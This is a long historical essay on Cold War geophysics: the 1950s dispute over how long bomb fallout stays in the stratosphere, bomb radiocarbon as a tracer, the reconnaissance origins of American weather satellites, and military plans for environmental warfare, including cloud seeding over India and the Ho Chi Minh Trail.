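Libby joined the AEC as a commissioner in 1954 and became its main scientific spokesman on fallout. He argued that the stratosphere mixed debris fairly evenly around the world and released only about 10 percent of it each year, so the average particle would stay up for ten years, give or take five. The historian Jerry Jessee explains in *Stratospheric Controversy* (2012) that Libby saw the stratosphere as a natural store in which strontium-90 could lose much of its radioactivity before it reached anyone.

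Machta thought this was bad meteorology. He and his colleague Robert List argued that about 20 percent of the fallout in the stratosphere came down each year, so it stayed up for five years on average, and that most of it landed in the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. They relied on a theory by the British-based scientists Alan Brewer and Gordon Dobson, who had studied water vapor and ozone. In this theory, air enters the stratosphere over the tropics, drifts toward the poles, especially in winter, and sinks at middle and high latitudes. Fallout should therefore be heavy there, and heaviest in spring.

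Libby accepted that more strontium was landing in northern middle latitudes, but he attributed the excess to smaller tests in Nevada and the Soviet Union, whose debris had never reached the stratosphere. When he presented new data in Switzerland in March 1958, Machta and List used the same data against him. In *Meteorological Interpretation of Sr90 Fallout*, they acknowledged that interpretations could still differ.

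Edward Martell, at the Air Force's Cambridge laboratories, proposed a third theory. He thought the fate of the debris depended on where the bomb exploded. Debris from American tests in the tropical Pacific might stay up for years and spread widely, but debris from Soviet tests in the far north entered the lowest part of the polar stratosphere and would come down within months.

### What settled it

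Measurements from the stratosphere at first fit neither side's account. Machta and List (1959), in *Analysis of Stratospheric Strontium-90 Measurements*, compared the amount of debris expected there with the amount AEC balloons had found. Bombs had put an estimated 39 megatons' worth of fission products into the stratosphere by the end of 1957. Given the yearly losses that each side proposed, between 20 and 24 megatons' worth should have been there in early 1957, but the balloon measurements indicated 7.8.

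Machta and List had little trust in the balloon figure. It came from four sites, with roughly one flight a month to each of four heights, and nobody knew what fraction of the tiny particles the filters caught. The estimate of how much debris the bombs had sent up was also weak, since one of its main assumptions rested on incomplete measurements from a single explosion. But they admitted that the balloon figure might be right, in which case debris was coming down much faster than even they had thought.

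Rain in early 1959 provided clearer evidence. The nuclear powers had stopped testing in November 1958, so debris in the lower air should have been gone by January. *A Comparison Between Spring 1959 Fallout and Stratospheric Air Content* (Machta and Muirayama, 1960) cites List's finding that more than 75 percent of the strontium-90 in rain at Pittsburgh and at Westwood, New Jersey, came from Soviet tests in October 1958. It had almost certainly come down from the stratosphere within months, which was very hard to reconcile with Libby's theory of a single stratospheric reservoir that emptied slowly. The finding fit Martell's theory best, and it also supported Machta's claim that stratospheric air comes down outside the tropics.

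Meanwhile the Defense Department's High Altitude Sampling Program (HASP) flew filters through the stratosphere on U-2s and other airplanes. The department concluded that half the debris came down in two years, which the public learned almost by accident. Herbert Loper, a retired general who advised the secretary of defense on atomic energy, gave the figure in private letters to Libby. Libby doubted it but said he had cut his own half-time from seven years to four. The correspondence also showed that more strontium-90 was falling on the United States than on any other part of the world.

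The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (1959), a group concerned with the political effects of science, credits Senator Clinton Anderson with getting the letters released. Anderson chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. He was angry that the Pentagon had published information about a secret series of nuclear explosions in space without first telling his committee, so he insisted on the release of the fallout letters.

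The various estimates are easier to compare on one scale. If the same fraction of the debris leaves every year, the half-time is 0.69 times the average stay:

| Estimate | Half-time | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| Libby, before 1959 | 7 years | 10 years |
| Machta and List, 1958–59 | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| Libby, revised | 4 years | 5.8 years |
| Defense Department, made public in 1959 | 2 years | 2.9 years |
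| HASP data, late 1958 to early 1960 | 16 months | 1.9 years |
| Project Stardust data, 1963 to 1966 | 10 months | 1.2 years |

The last two figures come from *Final Report on Project Stardust* (1967), by Feely, Katzman and colleagues at Isotopes, Inc., the company that analyzed the filters from the military's later sampling flights. Machta was right about the pattern and closer on the speed, but he too overestimated how long debris stays up, by a factor of about three or four.

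The length of storage mattered less for radioactive decay than Libby's argument implied. A strontium-90 atom lasts about 40 years on average, so:

share that decays before falling = average stay ÷ (average stay + 40 years)

Even in ten years aloft, only 20 percent of the strontium would have decayed, compared with 3 percent in 1.2 years. The bigger problem with a short stay was that strontium built up on the ground sooner, in the part of the world where most people and farms were, along with shorter-lived radioactive substances that would have decayed almost completely in ten years aloft.

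### Secrecy and the conflict of interest

The AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine paid for Machta's 1959 analysis, yet he still contradicted Libby, an AEC commissioner. His position was awkward, however, because he had to ask his opponent's agency for clearance. In November 1956 a scientist at the U.S. Weather Bureau (1956), very probably Machta, sent the AEC the text of a talk on strontium-90. He invited Libby to comment, because the talk mentioned Libby "liberally", and submitted it separately for a security review. The letter gives no sign that anyone had forced him to consult Libby.

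Secrecy probably did more harm than direct pressure. Scientists outside the government could measure strontium in soil and milk, but they could not easily find out how much debris each bomb had produced or what the U-2s had collected. Officials could therefore keep citing a ten-year stay in the stratosphere after others in the government had reason to doubt it.

In March 1959 a committee advising the Public Health Service recommended that the service take over from the AEC the main responsibility for protecting the public from radiation. Senator Lister Hill agreed, because the AEC had "other and perhaps conflicting responsibilities". John McCone, the AEC's chairman, told Congress that the agency would cooperate if its work went elsewhere.

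### Following the debris

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the military expanded its sampling flights under the name Project Stardust. According to Feely and colleagues, strontium-90 in the stratosphere reached 6.5 megacuries in early 1963, or roughly 45 kilograms. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing in the atmosphere. With a half-time of 10 months, the amount left should be:

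amount left = starting amount × (1/2)^(months ÷ 10)

After 40 months, in mid-1966, this gives 6.5 ÷ 16, or about 0.4 megacuries. The measured figure was about 0.5. Radioactive decay alone would have left 6.0, so nearly all the loss came from air and particles moving down into the troposphere.

The half-time of debris in the stratosphere depended heavily on the height and place of the explosion. American tests in 1958 produced tungsten-185, which entered the lowest layers of the tropical stratosphere and had a half-time there of eight months. To track much higher air, the designers of one bomb, Orange, added a tracer. The military exploded it 43 kilometers above the Pacific on August 12, 1958, releasing rhodium-102. Scientists found the rhodium at about 20 kilometers in the far north in October 1959. It did not reach the troposphere in quantity until about January 1961, almost two and a half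 years after the explosion.

Tungsten-185 sank as it moved toward the poles, as Brewer and Dobson's theory would suggest. But debris from Soviet tests rose as it moved toward the equator, and a steady current from the tropics to the poles could not have carried it that way. Feely and colleagues concluded that air also mixes back and forth along layers that slope down from the equator toward the poles. They tested three versions of a computer model, and only the one that mixed debris roughly along these layers reproduced the measurements.

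Debris moved slowly between the hemispheres. Four years after the Soviet tests of 1962, the northern polar stratosphere still contained more of their debris than the southern one. Most of the exchange took place during the southern winter. An accident in April 1964 added another tracer, plutonium-238, when a satellite's nuclear power source burned up at great height. The plutonium came down to 20 kilometers in each hemisphere early in that hemisphere's winter and reached the bottom of the stratosphere by the end of the season.

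Fallout also helped explain how stratospheric air enters the troposphere, the layer below it where most weather occurs. In the spring of 1963 Edwin Danielsen had airplanes sample the air along developing fronts over the southwestern United States. He found thin sheets of very radioactive air with the spin and layering typical of the stratosphere. The boundary between the two layers had folded, and a tongue of stratospheric air had slipped down beside the front.

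### Carbon from the bombs

Nuclear explosions also made radiocarbon, or carbon-14, the substance Libby had used to date ancient remains. An explosion releases neutrons, and when a nitrogen atom in the air captures one, it loses a proton and becomes carbon-14:

nitrogen-14 + neutron → carbon-14 + proton

Cosmic rays make radiocarbon in the same way, at a fairly steady rate. The bombs nearly doubled the amount in the air between 1955 and 1963, according to *Radiocarbon Tracers in Toxicology and Medicine*. Most of the added radiocarbon started in the stratosphere and came down as carbon dioxide. It was more plentiful in the north, where most of the testing had taken place, but by 1970 the hemispheres differed little.

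Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, had already used radiocarbon to study the sea, with some funding from the Office of Naval Research. The Navy had good reason to study how seawater mixes, partly because mixing spreads debris from underwater explosions, but the question about carbon dioxide seems to have come mostly from the scientists themselves.

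Burning coal and oil dilutes the radiocarbon in the air because these fuels are so old that their own radiocarbon has decayed. Suess had measured this dilution in tree rings and found it smaller than it would have been if all the carbon from fuel had stayed in the air. In a 1957 paper in *Tellus*, the journal Rossby had founded, Revelle and Suess calculated that a molecule of carbon dioxide spends about ten years in the air before it dissolves in the sea.

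The bombs provided a much stronger signal. If the ten-year figure is right and nothing comes back, the extra radiocarbon should decline like this:

share left = e^(−years ÷ 10)

That leaves 37 percent after ten years and 14 percent after 20. Radioactive decay is far too slow to explain this fall. *Turnover of Grassland Roots in Mountain Ecosystems Revealed by Their Radiocarbon Signature* uses a decay rate of 1/8,267 per year, so only about 0.12 percent decays in ten years. The rest of the decline reflects carbon moving from the air into the sea and plants. The real decline was more complicated than the formula. Plants sped it up by absorbing some of the extra radiocarbon, but some also returned to the air from the sea surface and dead plants, which slowed it.

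Exchange is also different from permanent removal. When a radioactive carbon atom enters the sea, an ordinary one may leave, so the radiocarbon in the air can fall while the total amount of carbon dioxide stays the same. Revelle realized that the chemistry of seawater limits how much extra carbon dioxide it can hold. Carbon dioxide in the air has to rise by about 10 percent to raise the carbon dissolved in surface water by 1 percent. He and Suess still overestimated the sea's uptake, believing it had absorbed most of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, but they warned that people were carrying out a "large scale geophysical experiment" with the atmosphere.

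Scientists emphasize different reasons why radiocarbon in the air kept falling. *Carbon turnover in the water-soluble protein of the adult human lens* attributes the decline to mixing into the land and sea, while *Variation in Human Bone Collagen Turnover Among Skeletal Elements* attributes it to fossil fuels. Mixing better fits the steep fall of the 1960s and 1970s. Fossil fuels became more important later and helped return radiocarbon in the air to its pre-bomb level around 2018 or 2019.

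### What scientists still learn from it

In 2024 Heather Graven of Imperial College London and her colleagues used bomb radiocarbon to check how much carbon plants take up. They estimated how much radiocarbon the tests had produced, then subtracted what had gone into the air and sea by the mid-1960s to find how much the land had absorbed. Most of the vegetation models that climate scientists use had put too little radiocarbon into plants. Graven's group concluded that plants now probably turn at least 80 billion metric tons of carbon a year into new growth, compared with 43 to 76 billion in the models. The result also implies that plants return carbon to the air sooner, so it does not mean they will remove more of the carbon dioxide people emit. The estimate depends on rather sparse measurements from the 1960s.

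Biologists use the same record to date living tissue. Food contains about as much radiocarbon as the air did when it grew, so a protein made in 1965 contains much more than one made in 1990. Researchers have used the difference to study how often the body replaces the proteins in the lens of the eye and the collagen in bone.

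## How did reconnaissance shape weather satellites?

The first American weather satellite grew out of a losing design for a spy satellite, and the civilian weather satellites of the late 1960s copied a secret military one. The military built its own weather satellites because clouds were spoiling its photographs of the Soviet Union. Its engineers got a weather camera to point straight down before NASA did, which also helped civilian forecasters. But the pictures needed for reconnaissance were much more useful for tracking storms than for computer forecasts.

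### Clouds over the target

Clouds could block a spy camera's view of the ground. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, the United States relied on CORONA, a satellite program run jointly by the CIA and the Air Force. Each CORONA satellite carried a limited amount of film, which it sent back to earth in capsules. According to *Dark Clouds*, Dwayne Day's series of articles in The Space Review, clouds often covered 40 to 50 percent of the early film. Controllers could soon keep the camera off during a cloudy pass, but to do so they needed to know where the clouds were.

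In April 1951, William Kellogg and Stanley Greenfield at RAND studied weather observation from orbit. They expected that weather flights over enemy territory would be nearly impossible in a future war, so they asked what a television camera about 650 kilometers up could add. Most meteorologists at the time would have expected it to add very little, because they worked from measurements of wind, pressure, temperature and humidity, and a picture of clouds supplied none of these.

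Kellogg and Greenfield tested the idea with photographs that V-2 rockets had taken over the American Southwest. They inferred the probable weather from the clouds and compared it with the weather reports for those days. According to The Space Review, they concluded that cloud pictures gave only limited information, partly because nobody had studied how clouds relate to larger weather patterns. Meteorologists would need a satellite to do that research properly. The two men also saw that a satellite could cover the oceans and show a whole storm at once.

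CIRA, an atmospheric research institute at Colorado State University, notes that the report was secret. The Air Force did not want to pay for satellites of any kind. Outside the secret work, Harry Wexler of the Weather Bureau published a picture in 1954 of how the weather might look from space. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Greenfield and Kellogg (1958) finally discussed the subject for a general audience of engineers in *Satellite Weather Reconnaissance*.

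In the late 1950s, the Air Force's Geophysics Research Directorate (GRD) also prepared for satellite pictures through Project Satellite Cloud Photo, which studied what forecasters could learn from televised images. To get realistic samples, GRD's John Conover attached a camera to a ballistic missile fired from Florida. The camera capsule separated high above the earth, took pictures and came down by parachute, and a crew recovered the film from the Atlantic.

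### From spy satellite to TIROS

The electronics company RCA entered the Air Force's competition for a reconnaissance satellite with a design built around a television camera, but lost to Lockheed in 1956. RCA then offered a very similar satellite to the Weather Bureau for photographing clouds, but the Bureau was not interested. In 1957 the Army's rocket team, under Wernher von Braun, paid RCA to develop it for reconnaissance. The Defense Department soon told the Army that spy satellites were the Air Force's job. According to Day, RCA manager Maurice Staton remembered von Braun answering, "let's look at clouds!"

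*A History of the Military Polar Orbiting Meteorological Satellite Program* (Hall, 2001) names a different Army buyer, the Signal Corps. Both may have been involved. The Defense Department's new Advanced Research Projects Agency took charge of the satellite, now called TIROS, in 1958. The White House moved it to NASA in April 1959 because it considered weather research mainly civilian work, and no military service was eager to pay for it. NASA launched TIROS 1 on April 1, 1960.

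TIROS weighed about 270 pounds and had two television cameras pointing out of its base. It spun to stay steady, which kept its axis pointing the same way in space, so the cameras faced the earth on one side of the orbit and away from it on the other. Even when they faced the earth, they often viewed it at a slant.

The pictures showed entire cloud systems, which no observer on the ground could see, but analysts had trouble locating them. The scientist Verner Suomi later described the problem as "Where the devil was north?" The satellite also wobbled because its own magnetic field interacted with the earth's. RCA's engineers found that a coil of wire carrying an electric current could stop the wobble and also steer the satellite. Staton recalled that NASA showed no interest because it was already planning a more advanced satellite, Nimbus, that would not spin.

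Air Force staff drew the first cloud map from TIROS pictures that working meteorologists received, Liebowitz reports. Herman (2022), in *Sunny with a chance of traffic*, describes the routine that the Weather Bureau then developed:

1. A ground station received the pictures, and the staff photographed them from a television screen.
2. Once the film was ready, after 15 to 20 minutes, a meteorologist laid a grid of latitude and longitude over each picture and mapped the clouds.
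3. The station sent the result by teletype to the Bureau's headquarters, where other meteorologists judged whether it was accurate enough to use.
4. Headquarters faxed the good maps to local forecasters, the Air Force and the Navy.

### The secret weather satellites

In April 1961 the government assigned NASA to develop a single weather satellite system for civilian and military users. Joseph Charyk, the under secretary of the Air Force, was also in charge of spy satellites, and that year he became the first head of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), an agency whose very name was classified. He did not think the NASA system would meet his needs, because it was at least two or three years away and was supposed to share data with other countries. TIROS was no help for Moscow because its orbit reached only 48 degrees north, and the city lies at almost 56 degrees.

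Charyk also needed pictures of the Soviet Union taken in the morning, shortly before the spy satellites passed over, and he did not want to explain publicly why. In the summer of 1961 he therefore set up a small secret program, meant to last only until NASA's system was ready. It went through several names before it became the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP).

Thomas Haig, an Air Force officer trained in meteorology and electrical engineering, had ten months and a fixed budget to get the first of four satellites ready. He had orders to cancel the program if it would miss the first launch date or cost too much. When a base plate cracked in testing, RCA asked for three more months. Haig's office gave the company ten days to find a solution, and within three days RCA had a plan that kept the original date.

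Haig's satellite rolled along its orbit like a wheel. The camera looked out from the rim, so it pointed straight down once in every turn, and horizon sensors triggered it at the right moment. To keep the satellite upright, controllers sent a current through a loop of wire around it, which made the loop a magnet that the earth's magnetic field could turn. Hall, the NRO's historian, credits the idea to Haig and a lieutenant, Ralph Hoffman. Staton's story suggests that RCA's engineers had discovered much the same thing while trying to fix TIROS.

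The orbit passed close to the poles, about 830 kilometers up, and crossed any given place at roughly the same local time each day. A satellite at that height circles the earth about 14 times a day. The earth turns underneath it, so successive passes cross the equator about 2,800 kilometers apart. Each picture was about 1,480 kilometers wide:

share of the equator covered = 1,480 ÷ 2,800 ≈ 53 percent

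Hall gives the planned coverage at the equator as 55 percent. At 60 degrees north, the passes are only about 1,400 kilometers apart, so the pictures left no gaps. The gaps in the tropics would have been a serious problem for a civilian service looking for hurricanes, but they mattered much less for observing the Soviet Union.

The first launch failed in May 1962. The second succeeded in August, and by December the satellite had returned 3,820 usable pictures, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weather or Not* (2013). Its pictures of the Caribbean helped the military plan reconnaissance flights during the Cuban missile crisis. But NASA's Scout rocket failed on three of the program's first five launches and put another satellite into a poor orbit, so Haig switched to converted Thor missiles.

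It is hard to say how much the early satellites helped CORONA. In 1963 and 1964 only 50 to 60 percent of its photographs were free of cloud, which was no better than before, according to The Space Review. Hall thinks that only about 40 percent would have been clear without forecasts, which would make 50 to 60 percent a modest success. The program also had no working satellite taking ordinary cloud pictures from May 1963 to January 1964. Forecasters at first misjudged what counted as cloudy because they did not allow for the spy camera's viewing angle.

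The forecasts improved later in the decade, when the Air Force combined satellite pictures with other reports in a computer analysis of the world's clouds. One weather satellite crossed the Soviet Union at about 7 a.m. and a second at about 11. In the 1970s, controllers used the first satellite's pictures to decide when to run the spy cameras and the second's to check the forecast.

### Southeast Asia

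North Vietnam stopped broadcasting its weather observations in September 1964, and the United States began its sustained bombing campaign a few months later. American forecasters in Saigon had too little data to advise the pilots. In March 1965 the Air Force launched a satellite that could record clouds over the region around noon and send the pictures directly to a new station at Saigon's Tan Son Nhut airfield. Within half an hour, commanders had a complete picture of the clouds over North and South Vietnam and parts of Laos and China. They could delay, recall or redirect a raid.

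By October 1965 the satellite pictures were good enough that the services canceled their routine daily weather flights in the region. General William Momyer, who ran the air war, called the satellites "the greatest innovation of the war". He still needed other sources, because cloud pictures did not show the wind at each height. American intelligence tried to get wind data from North Vietnamese radio messages, but for a time the North Vietnamese fooled it by altering the readings.

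Because of the war, the program also moved from the NRO to the regular Air Force in July 1965. The Air Force wanted it to serve troops and pilots as well as spy satellites. So many people were using the pictures that the program was hard to hide. The Air Force publicly acknowledged it in March 1973, but its origin in the NRO stayed secret for decades.

### What reached civilians, and when

NASA's Nimbus was late and expensive, so the Commerce Department pressed NASA to copy Haig's wheel design. The first civilian version, TIROS 9, flew in January 1965, only 29 months after the first successful military one. Nine more were launched between 1966 and 1969 as the country's regular civilian weather satellites, while Nimbus became a research program.

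Ideas also passed from the civilian program to the secret military one. David Johnson, who managed TIROS at the Weather Bureau, was one of the few people there who knew about the secret program, and he passed experiments on to it. One was a heat sensor by Suomi that weighed about six ounces. Infrared sensors, which could detect clouds at night, became standard on the military satellites.

Secrecy therefore did little to delay the basic spacecraft, but it delayed data and instruments more. In February 1970 the Air Force launched a new satellite model that could show details about 600 meters across, but the National Weather Service did not begin receiving the program's data routinely until December 1972. GRD had helped work out how to use satellite pictures before TIROS flew, yet Liebowitz reports that its scientists started improving the military satellites' instruments and cloud analysis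 only after the 1973 announcement.

Secrecy may have endangered the first astronauts to land on the moon. Hank Brandli, an Air Force weather officer in Hawaii, recalled seeing violent thunderstorms in secret pictures of the area where Apollo 11 was due to splash down in July 1969. He was not free to tell NASA what he had seen or how he had seen it. He eventually reached people who could act, and NASA moved the splashdown site. Brandli was sure the storms would have destroyed the parachutes, though that is his own judgment.

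### Pictures and numbers

Civilian forecasters who tracked storms found satellites useful immediately. In September 1961, TIROS pictures of one hurricane led to the discovery of another, Esther, the first hurricane discovered by satellite. The Weather Bureau and the Navy seeded Esther later that month.

Computer forecasters were much less impressed. Herman found that satellites contributed almost nothing to numerical weather prediction for more than a decade. TIROS mostly supplied pictures rather than the numerical data used in models. Local forecasters complained that balloons already gave them better data over the United States. In 1964 Jacob Bjerknes of UCLA called the pictures "marvelous eye-openers" but said that, for the same money, he would rather have weather ships. Herbert Holloman, who chaired the government's committee on atmospheric research, made a similar objection that year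 to a budget he was presenting.

Satellites became more useful to modelers in 1972, when a civilian one carried an instrument for measuring temperature at different heights. Warmer air gives off more infrared radiation. At wavelengths that air absorbs strongly, only radiation from high up escapes to space, while at weakly absorbed wavelengths, radiation from lower down escapes too. By comparing several wavelengths, scientists could estimate a temperature profile. Clouds distorted the measurements, and it took several more satellites to deal with the distortion.

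Herman blames the delay partly on the government's hurry to win international prestige with TIROS. This is plausible, but the satellite's origin in reconnaissance probably mattered too. RCA had a television camera because it had wanted to build a spy satellite, whereas scientists did not publish the method for measuring temperatures from space until 1959. A camera also gave the NRO almost exactly what it wanted, since its controllers mainly needed to know whether clouds were in the way.

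### One system or two?

Budget officials kept asking why the country needed two sets of weather satellites. In 1973 a study by the agencies involved concluded that a single system under the Air Force would be cheapest. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, rejected this because he thought the law required separate civilian and military space programs. In 1974 the agencies agreed to keep two fleets but base both on a new military spacecraft.

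The military's case for having its own weather satellites weakened when its last working one failed in August 1980. A replacement had fallen into the Pacific the month before. Until December 1982, the armed forces and the NRO had to use civilian satellites, which met most of their needs.

In 1994 President Clinton ordered the two programs to merge. Civilians in Maryland took control of the military satellites in 1998, but building the new joint satellites was much harder. Hall wrote in 2001 that he doubted one design could satisfy everyone on time and for less money. The project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget, and in 2010 the White House split it into civilian and military programs again.

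Civilian forecasters had meanwhile come to depend on DMSP's microwave sensors. Microwaves pass through most clouds, so the sensors can show a hurricane's structure beneath its cloud tops, even at night. They can also distinguish sea ice from open water. The Navy's center in Monterey processed the data and passed it on.

On July 1, 2025, NOAA's *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025) warned users that the Navy center would stop sharing the program's data by the end of the month. Hurricane season had already begun, and MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported alarm among forecasters. Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said the cutoff had been part of a modernization effort. After hearing from other agencies, officials decided to keep sharing the data until the sensor failed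 or the program reached its planned end in September 2026. The decision allowed the National Snow and Ice Data Center to continue several sea-ice records.

By September 2025, the military's replacement for the microwave sensors, the WSF-M satellite, was already supplying data to NOAA. The old and new data both came through the center in Monterey, so NOAA lost both at once when the center had a power problem on September 25, according to NOAA's *SSMI/S and WSF-M Data Outage* (2025).

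## Did planning for environmental warfare feed concern for the global environment?

Planning for environmental warfare fed concern for the global environment, mostly through the scientists, measurements and computer models that military money supported. People also had other reasons to worry about the planet, some of which had little to do with the armed forces. Most of the plans were never carried out. The main exception was in Southeast Asia, where American commanders used satellite pictures to find clear skies for bombing while other airplanes seeded clouds to wash out enemy roads.

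### Hamblin's argument

In *Arming Mother Nature* (2013), the historian Jacob Hamblin argues that military planners helped create "catastrophic environmentalism", the idea that people can damage the whole planet. He explains in *The strange military origins of environmentalism*, published in The Conversation, that scientists looking for ways to turn nature against an enemy had to ask whether humans could make drastic and lasting changes to the earth. They also had to work out how vulnerable their own countries were. *A Vulnerable Earth*, a review of the book in Distillations, says that supporters of environmental warfare in the 1940s first had to overcome a common belief that the earth was too large and stable for people to affect.

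Hamblin's most striking evidence comes from NATO. In May 1960 the most powerful earthquake ever recorded struck Chile and sent 35-foot waves across the Pacific. American Scientist (2014) recounts that scientists and officers at NATO headquarters saw a military opportunity in the disaster. They thought a hydrogen bomb in the right place might set off an earthquake and send a tsunami at an enemy. Other proposals were to melt the polar ice and drown coastal cities, to redirect an ocean current, and to burn huge areas of vegetation to change the local climate.

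Hamblin also points to people who did both military and environmental work. Oxford botanists who published on biodiversity helped British commanders in Malaya kill enemy crops. Several scientists who advised governments on the 1977 treaty against environmental warfare also worked on early studies of human-caused climate change.

The thesis comes in two versions. In a passage quoted in Dialogue Earth's *The violent side of environmentalism*, Hamblin writes that nobody could have discovered global warming without projects funded by the American military. The publisher's description, in NetGalley's *Arming Mother Nature* (2013), says the Pentagon influenced environmentalism more than the counterculture did. The first claim is about who paid for the science and the second is about where a political movement got its ideas, so the first could be true even if the second is false.

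### MacDonald's list of weapons

Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist at UCLA and a member of President Johnson's Science Advisory Committee, described possible environmental weapons in a 1968 essay, "How to Wreck the Environment". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974) reprints it.

MacDonald began with the energy in storms. A single tornado funnel uses as much energy as about 50 kilotons of explosives, and a moderate hurricane may draw the equivalent of more than 1,000 megatons from the sea. No country could overpower such systems, so an attacker would have to find an instability, where a small push could release stored energy. Supercooled clouds were the obvious example, because a little silver iodide makes them freeze and give off heat.

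His most ambitious example was the Antarctic ice sheet. Pressure keeps the bottom of the ice close to its melting point, and a theory by A. T. Wilson held that a film of water there could let the whole sheet slide into the sea. MacDonald suggested starting the slide with nuclear explosions and estimated that one megaton would melt about 100 million tons of ice. This is about eight times too high. A megaton is about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, and melting a kilogram of ice takes 334,000 joules:

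4.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 334,000 ≈ 12.5 billion kilograms, or 12.5 million metric tons

A hundred megatons would therefore melt a layer only about a tenth of a millimeter thick under the whole ice sheet. MacDonald was relying on gravity to supply most of the energy, but he had no evidence that such a thin film of water would start the slide.

Other parts of the essay have aged better. MacDonald wrote that carbon dioxide from burning fuel had already warmed the lower atmosphere by a few tenths of a degree Fahrenheit. He also thought a country might open a temporary "hole" in the ozone layer over a target, exposing people and crops to ultraviolet light. He worried most about secrecy. Droughts and storms happen naturally, so a country could wage a "secret war" for years without its victims knowing. He thought such weapons were unlikely to be attractive in open combat any time soon.

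### Seeding clouds over India

By the time the essay appeared, the United States had secretly seeded clouds over two parts of Asia. In January 1967 an Air Force transport flew four Cessnas to Delhi for a project called GROMET. Drought was threatening the harvest in Bihar and eastern Uttar Pradesh, and the Indian government had agreed to let the Americans try to make rain. The crews entered as tourists, and officials planned to tell any reporters who asked that the project was agricultural and meteorological research.

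Harper shows that the U.S. State Department wanted to relieve the drought without drawing attention, while the Defense Department wanted a place to test new seeding devices from the Navy laboratory at China Lake. Those devices were secret, and the military was trying out the same technique over Laos.

The team waited weeks for suitable clouds over Bihar and finally found some to seed on February 12. Ambassador Chester Bowles reported that seeding had probably made some clouds produce rain, but that dry air had evaporated it on the way down. Even where rain seemed to reach the ground, nobody could measure how much had fallen. The project cost at least $300,000, according to Denton's *Ecological Militarism*, and by 1972 officials had to concede that its effect was unclear. India had a very good harvest later in 1967 because of the summer monsoon, better seed and more fertilizer.

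### Rain on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The Pentagon hoped that cloud seeding in Laos would lengthen the rainy season, soften the roads of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, cause landslides and wash out river crossings. North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south along this network of mostly unpaved roads, which became almost impassable every rainy season.

In October 1966 a team under China Lake's supervision made 56 test seedings over Laos and reported that more than 85 percent of the clouds had responded. President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, warned him that other countries would accuse the United States of opening a "Pandora's box". Johnson approved the operation anyway. From March 20, 1967, to July 5, 1972, crews flew 2,602 missions and dropped 47,409 seeding canisters, mostly over Laos but also over parts of North Vietnam, South Vietnam and Cambodia. The program cost about $3.6 million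 a year. The crews also sent in ordinary weather reports, which helped hide the seeding.

The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30 percent in limited areas, but there were too few weather stations on the ground to check this. The agency had calculated the figure partly from the number of canisters dropped, so it assumed that the canisters worked. Crews also stopped choosing clouds at random once regular operations began, so the operations did not provide a fair comparison.

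Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster, who briefed senators on the program in March 1974, called the results "limited and unverifiable". He used June 1971 as his example. Crews had judged 1,275 of that month's 1,391 canisters successful. Sensors in eastern Laos had counted more than 9,000 trucks and other carriers a week at the start of April, and fewer than 900 by the end of June. But Soyster also explained that the monsoon normally makes these roads very difficult or impossible to use by late June. Traffic fell sharply in the week of the heaviest seeding, and also in a week when a typhoon was bringing rain.

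### Nile Blue

The Pentagon also worried that a rival might change the climate, on purpose or by accident. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded a program called Nile Blue to study the effects of such a change. The journalist Sharon Weinberger traces the program to March 1971, when the Soviet Union set off three underground nuclear explosions to test a way of digging canals. Soviet planners hoped to divert rivers from the Arctic Ocean south to farmland. ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, feared that this could alter the world's climate.

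The explosions may have given the program new urgency, but the research had begun before them. *Climate Modification and National Security* (Rapp, 1970), a talk given in September 1970, described climate work that had been under way at RAND for about a year. The CIA had issued a report on Soviet weather and climate modification that February. Rapp thought a deliberate attack on the American climate was possible but not very likely. He was more worried that another country would accidentally harm the United States while trying to improve its own conditions.

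RAND's first experiment removed the ice from the Arctic Ocean in a computer model. But Edward Lorenz had described how small errors grow, so a difference between runs with and without ice might come from such errors rather than the missing ice. RAND therefore repeated the runs with small random errors in the starting temperatures. If removing the ice changed the average winds more than the random errors did, its removal was probably responsible. Early results suggested that it was, since the average circulation was significantly different 30 to 60 days after the ice was removed.

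The results did not yet reveal much about climate, which has to be studied over years rather than weeks. Computers were too slow to run the model for that long, and the model's oceans could not respond to changes in the air. RAND was preparing to use ILLIAC IV, an ARPA supercomputer, and was working on a better ocean model.

John Perry, an Air Force meteorologist who took over Nile Blue in 1971, ended its secrecy so that university scientists would work on it. He had a budget of about $3 million, including $400,000 for studies of past climates that researchers could use to test climate models. Weinberger reports that the money saved RAND's climate modeling when the National Science Foundation was about to cancel it. Warren Wiscombe, a mathematician who became a climate scientist through the program, credits it with bringing separate specialties together.

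Weinberger goes too far in calling this the first American government research on climate change. The Navy had helped fund Roger Revelle's work on carbon dioxide in the 1950s, and Rapp himself praised the climate models of a civilian government laboratory. ARPA ended its program in 1976, and civilian agencies continued the work.

### From a newspaper column to a treaty

In March 1971 the columnist Jack Anderson revealed the cloud seeding over the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Dennis Doolin, a senior Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, later told senators that he first heard of it from Anderson's reporting. Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island asked the Pentagon for the facts and learned only that they were classified. In April 1972 the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, told the Senate that the United States had never seeded clouds over North Vietnam. In fact, it had done so in 1967 and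 1968, before Laird took office. He privately corrected himself in January 1974, saying he had only just found out.

More evidence came out in the meantime. *Weather Modification and War* (Caplan, 1973), by an antiwar meteorologist, lists references to rainmaking in the Pentagon Papers (a leaked history of the war) and a 1972 exposé by the reporter Seymour Hersh. Caplan also recounts that the American delegation to the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm weakened a resolution asking countries to be open about activities that might affect the climate and to consult one another about them. The military had objected to the resolution.

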